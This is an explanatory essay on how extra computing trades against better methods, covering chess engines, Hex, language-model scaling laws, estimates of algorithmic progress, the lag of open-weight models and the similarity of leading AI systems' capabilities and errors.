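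That ratio of almost 900 doesn't show how much extra computing makes up for a weaker program, because running a large neural network on one position takes far more computing than Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation. AlphaZero also ran on Google's specialised AI chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors, so there was no obvious way to give both the same amount of computing.

Critics, including Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, also complained that Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. It had to spend exactly a minute on each move, although its programmers had worked hard on its method for choosing when to take longer. It had no opening book, and a newer version was available.

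The complaint about memory was reasonable. *Useful data* shows that a later Stockfish lost 95 points when testers cut this memory from 256 megabytes to one, almost as much as the 100-point lead that corresponds to AlphaZero's winning score of 64 per cent. DeepMind answered with a 1,000-game match, published in 2018, in which Stockfish had more memory and normal control over its time. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, which still gave it a lead of about 52 points, though the fairer conditions may have reduced its lead.

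Whether AlphaZero's design or Stockfish's is weaker depends on how much computing is available, and the order can reverse when there is little. On a 200 MHz Pentium, a 1990s processor, hippke estimated that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's methods, would play at a rating of about 3000. Stockfish 8 reached the same level with half the computing.

In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that runs efficiently on ordinary processors. Stockfish 12, the first version with the network, finished 174 points above Stockfish 11 in one of the project's tournaments. Yu Nasu had invented this kind of network in 2018 for computer shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish became more like AlphaZero because its developers adopted a method that worked better, which is how one would expect convergence to happen, given Sutton's account.

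### Training and search in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex games can't end in a draw, so draws can't hide differences in strength as they do in chess. The board can also be any size, which let Jones vary the difficulty of the task as well as the amount of computing.

Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer with one neuron, and the largest had eight layers with 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play about 700 million games in total. To anchor the rating scale, he matched the best snapshots against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

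On every board, playing strength rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training computing, until it levelled off at perfect play. In Jones's summary, a player with twice its opponent's computing wins about two games in three. He notes that such a player would win exactly two times in three in a simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of computing and the highest number wins. He treats the similarity as a coincidence until somebody finds it in other games.

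Each step up in board size multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven. If player B has just enough for perfect play on a 7×7 board and player A has ten times as much, they are equal on that board. On an 8×8 board, A still plays perfectly, but B has only a seventh of the computing it needs and is about 420 points behind, so A should win about 92 per cent of games. On a 9×9 board, neither plays perfectly, and A leads by the full 500 points and should win about 95 per cent. Giving both players more computing would make them equal on the 9×9 board, but Jones's formula would then predict a gap on some larger board.

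The networks also search during play, and Jones measured how far training can replace that search. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training computing let a network reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the computing per move, so a player that had searched 64 positions before each move would need only about four. The saving stops when the search is down to a single position. Jones had expected search during play to take much less computing than training. He explains the nearly even trade between them by saying that search deals with only one position, while training has to prepare for all of them.

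Jones's players all use the same basic method, so his study measures the effect of extra computing and doesn't compare different designs. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling for AlphaZero players in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

### Known rules and cheap practice

A commenter on Christiano's post argued that chess is a poor guide to AI because people choose to study it for how long and steadily it has improved. The commenter said that nearly all the progress on some problems has come from hardware, while on others a single paper cut the computing required by 20 orders of magnitude. Christiano replied that he knew of very few such breakthroughs on problems people already cared about, and that he would gladly pay for similar studies of factoring.

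The rules of chess and Hex never change, both players can see the whole board, and a program can work out exactly what follows from any move with very little computing. Stockfish 8 examined 17.5 million positions per move at the top of hippke's range, and Jones's graphics cards played about a thousand games a second. A system that designs drugs or gives business advice has no fast, exact simulator of this kind, so extra computing can make up for a weaker method only to the extent that the system can predict results without trying its ideas out.

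## How far language-model designs differ at equal computing

Researchers usually compare language-model designs by how well each one predicts text after a given amount of training. The usual measure is the loss, which is high when a model gave little probability to the tokens that came next. As developers use more computing for training, the loss falls along a fairly regular curve. Researchers can compare two designs' curves to work out how many times as much computing one needs to match the other's loss at any scale.

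### Constant gaps and growing gaps

The curve often fits a formula called a scaling law:

L = E + A / C^α

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, *A*/*C*^α, is avoidable and falls faster as *C* grows if the scaling exponent α is larger.

Measured values of the exponent α are small, so reducing the loss even slightly takes much more computing. If α is 0.1, halving the avoidable loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much computing.

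Suppose two designs both have an α of 0.1, but the weaker one's *A* is 10 per cent higher. The weaker design then needs 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as much computing to reach the same loss. This factor is the same for a tiny experiment and the largest training run, because *C* cancels out.

If the exponents differ, *C* no longer cancels and the exchange rate depends on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted curves to small transformers and to LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. For a modern transformer they found an α of 0.093 and an *A* of 86.2. For the LSTM they found 0.067 and 39.7. They set *E* at 1.9 for both. These rounded figures imply the following:

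| Training operations | Transformer's loss | LSTM's loss | Computing the LSTM needs to match the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 4.70 | 5.26 | 15 times as much |
| 10^18 | 3.73 | 4.37 | 90 times |
| 10^22 | 2.68 | 3.23 | 3,200 times |
| 10^26 | 2.23 | 2.62 | 120,000 times |

Only the first row is close to the range the experiments covered, so the other rows mainly show how the formula behaves. From 10^18 to 10^26 operations, the difference in loss shrinks from 0.64 to 0.39, while the exchange rate rises from 90 to 120,000. Both designs are approaching the same minimum loss, so their scores get closer even as matching the transformer takes far more computing. Stockfish 14 and 17 showed a similar pattern in chess, where draws narrowed the rating gap while the exchange rate rose.

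### Rankings that change with scale

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a transformer's loss falls as a power of its size, the amount of training data and the computing used to train it. They also found that the network's shape, such as whether it was wide or deep, made little difference over a wide range of scales. A different kind of network could still have a different exponent.

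Early evidence on whether architecture affects scaling exponents was mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues that found little change in exponents across architectures, and a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol in which transformers improved more steeply than LSTMs at modelling speech.

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures by training more than 100 models, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same text for the same number of steps. The ordinary transformer improved fastest with scale, but it wasn't the best design at every size.

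The Evolved Transformer, a variant produced by an automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary transformer at the smallest size, 2.45 against 2.47. At the largest size its loss was higher, 1.55 against 1.49, although it used more computing. The Performer replaces attention with an approximation that needs less computing. It gained 2.7 per cent from an increase in size, while the ordinary transformer gained 8.4 per cent from the same increase.

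The ranking also depended on the task. The largest Funnel Transformer, a variant that shortens the text as it passes through the layers, had a loss of 1.61, as did an ordinary transformer that used slightly less computing. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the Funnel Transformer scored 68.0 and the ordinary transformer scored 78.3. An exchange rate based on loss would not reflect this difference.

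Some of these differences may come from tuning. Training every model for the same number of steps doesn't make the best use of computing for each design, and Tay and colleagues say they scaled up their largest Switch Transformer poorly. Still, the results are good evidence against choosing a design based on one small test.

### Where past improvements came from

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated how quickly better methods had reduced the computing needed to train a language model. Their rate implies about a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

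The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They took a small modern transformer, put back older versions of parts such as its activation function, normalisation and method of recording word order, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes increased the computing needed by less than a factor of two.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs with transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold total, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Published estimates of further gains are about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9-fold gain gives a total of about 76-fold, far below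 22,000-fold.

Scale could explain most of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, replacing LSTMs with early transformers cut the computing needed by a factor of 352, and dividing computing better between model size and data cut it by another factor of 3.7.

This second change corrected a rule that Kaplan and colleagues had proposed. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times as much computing would make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, which in this case means roughly ten times each. The newer rule is usually called Chinchilla scaling. The two rules give similar results at small scales, so the mistake wasted much computing only when training runs got bigger.

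Improvements that help equally at every scale multiplied the savings by about 2.6, bringing the total to a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold gain counts the same, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of this. With only 10^16 operations, the same inventions might reduce the computing needed by a factor of just 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, would give over ten years. Because a large company trains with more computing, it gains far more from adopting the transformer than a university laboratory does.

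The total is very uncertain and could range from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, even with the loss at 10^16 operations held at its measured value. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might scale better. Researchers long thought SGD, a simple training method, was inherently worse for transformers than the more elaborate Adam, until Srećković and colleagues found settings that almost closed the gap.

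The line between constant and scale-dependent gains is also not very sharp. Gundlach and colleagues count the gains from changes made to transformers since 2017 as constant, because the older version's exponent, 0.089, is close to the modern version's 0.093. But if that difference persisted, the older transformer would need about 1.1 times as much computing as the modern one at 10^16 operations and twice as much at 10^22.

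Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the gain from mixture-of-experts networks also grows with scale. It cites one estimate of 7 times at 10^22 operations and another of 20 times at 10^20, both increasing with scale. The estimates disagree about the size of the gain, but both are well above the constant factor of 2 in Gundlach and colleagues' total.

### Newer recurrent and diffusion models

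The table comparing LSTMs with transformers uses a basic LSTM of a kind available in 2012. Recurrent networks, which carry a running summary forward, have improved since then. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that xLSTM, a modern recurrent design, performs better than transformers for the same amount of training computation.

It suggests that the difference comes from how the work grows with the length of a text. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that part of the work, while the corresponding work in xLSTM only doubles. Developers can use the computation saved to train a larger network. When both designs make the best use of their training computation, models of the same size perform about equally, so the larger xLSTM performs better.

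Developers therefore seem to have closed the gap by redesigning the recurrent network. Based on Gundlach and colleagues' curves, extra computing alone would not have closed it. The comparison also depends on text length. Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens, where attention requires fairly little extra computing.

The supply of text can also change which design is best. A fuller scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in their work on Chinchilla, treats model size, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*, separately:

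L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

With 10 billion tokens, the last term is 0.65, so the loss can't fall below 2.34 however large the model is. With a trillion tokens, the lower limit is 1.87. The formula assumes the model trains on each piece of text only once. When developers run out of new text, they can reuse old text, and some designs learn more from repetition than others.

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared the two kinds when trained on a limited supply of text. The left-to-right models did better at first, near the computing budget at which one pass through the text is optimal under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. With more passes, they soon stopped improving and began to overfit, matching the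 training text more closely but predicting new text less well. The diffusion models kept improving and overtook them.

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of this advantage to randomly hiding tokens during training, which also works for left-to-right models. When trained with that kind of randomness and a penalty on large parameters, left-to-right models learned at least as much from limited data as diffusion models did. If this is right, developers can narrow the gap between the two designs by copying a training method from one to the other, much as Stockfish improved by adopting a neural network.

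### Effective compute in forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress combine computing and better methods into a single number. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as the computing used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency over a reference method. A model trained with 10^25 operations, using methods ten times as efficient as the reference, has 10^26 operations of effective compute.

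A forecaster can then estimate how much effective compute an ability requires and when developers will have it. Suppose the ability needs 100 times today's amount. If training budgets grow fourfold and methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and reaches the target in 1.9 years. If methods instead become ten times as efficient each year, it takes 1.2 years. If budgets stop growing, it takes 4.2 years at the slower rate of improvement and 2 years at the faster one.

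Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* takes its rate of efficiency improvement from image recognition, where methods became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, and applies a multiplier because progress towards more general AI may be faster or slower. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the scenario *AI 2027* and the economic model GATE both assume smooth yearly efficiency gains at every level of computing.

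The assumed rate of software progress can move a forecast by years. Ajeya Cotra's model originally gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Epoch AI reports an argument that this was more than a decade too late because she had underestimated software progress. Cotra had lowered her estimate of that progress partly because benchmarks may exaggerate progress on real work. Tom Davidson used a similar argument in his forecasts of how quickly AI could go from useful to transformative.

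### Why estimates of yearly progress differ

Published estimates of how much more efficient training becomes each year range from less than 2 times to 60 times, but they measure different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is growth of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3. The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly bias the estimate, and that the true rate could be much lower.

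In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the rate at about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, then used three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability rises when developers increase computing but keep the same methods and data. They attributed the rest of the progress to better methods and data.

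The wide range comes mostly from converting capability into computing. In their model, capability rises by *k* times the natural logarithm of computing. If better methods add 0.3 points of capability in a year, that gain is equivalent to a 4.5-fold increase in computing when *k* is 0.20 and a 12-fold increase when *k* is 0.12. Estimates of *k* ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama families, and the researchers couldn't explain why the newest family's value was so low.

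The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the computing needed to train a model to an existing level of capability falls. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark, the author identified the models that reached the score with less computing than any earlier model, then measured the trend. The median trend was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The trends for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so the average depends heavily on the weights. The author's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

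Catching up can be much faster than advancing the frontier because a new model can learn from an older one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training computing, not counting the computing used to train the teacher. A developer who already has the best model has no better model to learn from, so a catch-up rate of 60 doesn't mean that the frontier would advance as if computing grew 60-fold.

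A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. When the author removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Other objections still apply. Developers increasingly train for the benchmarks themselves, and newer models often do more computing when they answer, which a count of training operations does not include.

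In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives a personal best guess of about 10 times a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Better data for these stages could raise the rate, but there is too little public information about their computing to measure it well.

### When one factor isn't enough

Effective compute is calculated as if a better method multiplied computing by the same factor at every scale. If the factor grows with scale, some of the apparent progress in methods comes from larger training budgets. Gundlach and colleagues' total gain of 3,360 times over 11 years averages 2.1 times a year. The factor of 20 they suggest for 10^16 operations would average 1.3 times a year over the same period. At that rate, the 100-fold gain in the earlier example with fixed budgets would take about 17 years,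 compared with 4.2 years at 3 times a year.

The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on the reference method. If developers train mixture-of-experts transformers with larger budgets each year but invent nothing new, the models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs. It doesn't grow when measured against ordinary transformers, assuming the mixture-of-experts models have a constant twofold advantage over them.

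This affects whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI software without more hardware. Ho now thinks this is less likely than he did before, because many past gains may have depended on bigger training runs, but he doesn't rule it out. Forethought is less sure whether the evidence makes it more or less likely, since methods that look useless in small experiments might turn out to work with much larger budgets. It thinks a legal cap on the size of training runs would hold back progress for longer than you would expect if you assumed a constant threefold gain each year.

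Some advantages may shrink with scale instead. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. They found that newer data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. They suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare. Forethought cites a paper that goes further, concluding that filtering the data helps at small scales but that a developer with enough computing does best without it. The argument that computing eventually makes up for a cruder method may therefore be right for data selection.

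Patel and Han's separate factors multiply to 44, but using the newest data and recipe together cut the computing needed by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 a year. Their rate is low partly because they studied small models and left out later stages of training.

The factors also depend on the test. Patel and Han used fairly easy questions, mostly multiple choice, on which models trained on a collection called the Pile did much worse than models trained on the 2019 data. The Pile includes computer code, patents, legal opinions and medical papers, which probably help little with such questions. They expect a coding test to favor different data. The passing score can matter too. In image recognition, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a higher passing score makes better methods look more important, because early designs might need an enormous amount of computing to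 reach it.

Beren Millidge compares two language models, Qwen3 and the older Llama 2, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Qwen3 learned from huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Qwen3 is much better at the tasks people usually test, but Millidge thinks Llama 2 probably knows far more about obscure forum posts from 2008. Few people need that knowledge, but on a test of it the exchange rate between the two models would favour Llama 2.

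## Whether the leading AI systems have similar capabilities

Companies rarely disclose how much computing they use to train their best models, so outsiders can't calculate how much computing one model would need to match another, as Gundlach and colleagues did for small networks. They can only compare how well the finished systems perform. The leading systems perform similarly on broad collections of tests but differ more on hard new problems. Much of the similarity probably comes from companies building the same kind of system.

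### Changes of lead

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, using the approach of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three from every available result at once, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

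The same gap between two models on the index can mean a large or small difference in their scores on a particular test. The visual puzzles in ARC-AGI have a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so models at 141.4 and 149.4 on the index should score about 30 and 70 per cent. Models at 165 and 173 are also eight points apart, but should score 98 and nearly 100 per cent.

Epoch AI has counted how often a new model takes first place. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

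The frequent changes of lead suggest that no model keeps an advantage for long, but they are weaker evidence that rival companies are equally capable. Epoch AI counts a change of lead whenever the top estimated score rises, however slightly. It reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks, while the 90 per cent interval for GPT-5.5 was about ten points wide. Some changes of lead were also between models from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook its o1-mini and its GPT-5 overtook its o3-pro.

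The distance between companies at a single time is more informative. These are the best-scoring models from five companies in figures that Epoch AI published in late May 2026:

| Company | Model | Released in 2026 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 |
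| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 |

The first four are within about four points of each other, or between three and four months of progress at the recent rate. This gap is small but may still matter in practice. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI reports that when it launched the index, a model scoring five points higher could handle tasks roughly twice as long. If this still holds, OpenAI's model could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as Meta's and three times as long as Moonshot's.

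By November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch tried these and four other models on real tasks from its own office, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

A single score can also hide different strengths. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that most people do almost perfectly on puzzles like ARC-AGI but score near chance on hard science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single ranking can reflect both results, so the paper uses four scores. Two AI models with the same overall score may also differ in this way, though probably by less.

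### Models that anyone can download

The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have consistently trailed the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Epoch measured the delay for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by finding the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated its index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the earlier leader in at least 5 per cent of these samples.

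The average lag was four months, but it would have been six if Epoch had required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher. The average gap was 8 points. The leading models gain 14 points a year, so they take about seven months to gain 8, and six months may therefore be closer to what most people mean by a lag.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One consists of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. In the other, a model has to attack simulated networks from start to finish. One of these attacks has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

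GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the separate tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI cautions that it had few simulated networks to test on, and that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

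| Test | Period | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's hacking tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's hacking tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch's hacking index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch's furniture-assembly test | September 2026 | About 7 months |

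The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The tests differ, so the table can't show a precise trend, but the lag is clearly not heading towards zero. A constant lag in months means a constant gap in capability if the best models improve steadily, and a growing gap if their improvement accelerates.

A lag can also be short even when the gap in capability is large. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) compared models on a different index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, separately judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

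Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Epoch has also seen some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively for public benchmarks. Epoch's comparison also leaves out models without enough public results, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

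For a task that never gets harder, the lag hardly matters in the long run, because within a year people will probably be able to download a model that can do whatever the best closed model can do today. The downloadable model may also be cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, at advertised prices. But the lag matters to people defending computer networks, because it gives them a few months to prepare before attackers can download the same abilities without safeguards.

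### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, many of them still unsolved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 of his conjectures, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

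A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Nobody had published a solution, so no model could have learned one from its training data.

Astra's advantage on these two problems seems real, at least with this software and budget. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, and never spent more than $271. If each of the other four models had even a 50 per cent chance on each problem, all eight of their attempts would fail only about once in 250. The score of two problems to none could easily be luck on its own, because if two equally good models solve two problems between them, there is about a one in four chance that a particular one will solve both.

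The advantage may not be purely mathematical. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model could find a correct argument but run out of money before translating it into Lean. The software around a model can also greatly change its results, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and the same software may suit some models better than others.

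The budgets weren't equal either. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch used Sol's, which were about half as high. Astra's unsuccessful attempts therefore cost between $545 and $572. Epoch corrected for this by counting only the solutions that had cost $300 or less at the real prices. This excluded a third conjecture, which Astra had disproved for $405.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or different tools. Including the original run, the results were:

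| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

Astra solved five conjectures in all, at a cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Extra computing therefore added some capability. Conjectures 548 and 571 each cost more than $300 to solve, and Astra solved each in only one of three tries, so a single attempt at the standard budget would have missed them.

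Astra's 14 successes in 192 attempts were very unevenly spread. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, they would have covered about a dozen conjectures. Astra solved two conjectures every time and never solved most of the others. For those, repeating an attempt a few times didn't make up for the lack of a better method. But Astra made only two to five attempts at each conjecture, so Epoch can't rule out that it would solve some of them with a larger budget.

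These results don't show how much more computing Astra's rivals would need to match it, because only Astra got the extra attempts. Astra's successful attempts on conjecture 74 cost $159 on average. Sol failed with $300, so it may need more than about twice as much money, but the factor could be three or a million. Money is also an imperfect measure of computing, since prices include each company's profit margin.

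*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, so a few months can make a large difference on problems like these. It is hard to tell how much of the progress came from a better system and how much from a bigger budget without knowing what OpenAI spent on each conjecture, including failed attempts.

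### Representations and mistakes

Systems with similar scores may reach their answers in different ways. However, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared internal model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data.

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. Two networks may use lists of different lengths, and the same position in each list may stand for different things, so researchers can't compare the numbers directly. Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as similar:

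1. They took about a thousand pictures with captions, and gave the pictures to an image network and the captions to a language model.
2. For each picture, they found the ten others with the closest representations in the image network.
3. They did the same for the captions in the language model.
4. They calculated what share of these neighbours the two networks had in common.

For example, if both networks place a terrier close to other dogs, the share of neighbors they have in common goes up. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with image networks, even though those models had learned only from text. In a separate comparison of 78 image networks, the more capable ones agreed more with each other.

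The agreement between language and image networks was still low. The highest scores were around 0.16, meaning the networks shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01, so the networks do have something in common. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

Later work gives some support to a narrower version of the hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated text representations from one model's format into another's without training on matched examples. This would be very hard if the two models had organised their representations in unrelated ways. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Fabian Gröger and colleagues, finds that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because they are larger. Correcting for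 this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

Two systems could agree perfectly about which items are neighbours and still differ in capability. For example, both could place a theorem near the same related theorems, but only one might be able to prove it.

Shared mistakes bear on whether models have similar capabilities. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their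 companies and architectures differed.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion, finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes even after adjusting for accuracy. The adjustment is necessary because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated.

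Some of this similarity in errors may come from the questions. A wrong option can tempt any reader, and answer keys contain errors. If the key is wrong, two excellent models will both give the true answer and appear to make the same mistake. As models improve, faulty questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors, so the errors will look more alike even if the models' real weaknesses differ.

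### Common origins

Most of today's leading models are transformers or closely related architectures. They learn from overlapping collections of text, and their developers read the same papers and adopt methods that work for others, as Sutton's account of the field would predict. Some developers also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

Similar scores and similar mistakes among related AI systems are little evidence of how a fundamentally different design would perform. Kim and colleagues compared different architectures, but these were mostly variations on the transformer. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that researchers' shared preferences and hardware might account for some of the convergence they found.

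Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, could make the weaker model look closer to the stronger one than it is. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 at hacking but fell far behind the leading US models. The article suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This is plausible because a model trained on ordinary answers might learn the stronger model's common skills but not its rarest ones, though the test scores alone can't confirm it.

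A more informative experiment would vary the design and the data separately. Researchers could train transformers and xLSTMs on two collections of text that have no documents in common and contain no output from other models. They could then compare the mistakes of models that share a design, a collection, both or neither. If models that share neither still make the same mistakes as often as models that share both, shared design and data can't explain the similarity. If their mistakes are much less alike, the convergence among today's models comes at least partly from shared design or data.

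Even this would be a fairly weak test, because both designs are neural networks that learn from human writing by small adjustments to their parameters. A stronger test would include a system that works quite differently, such as one that searches for programs, and would let specialists in each design tune their own system.

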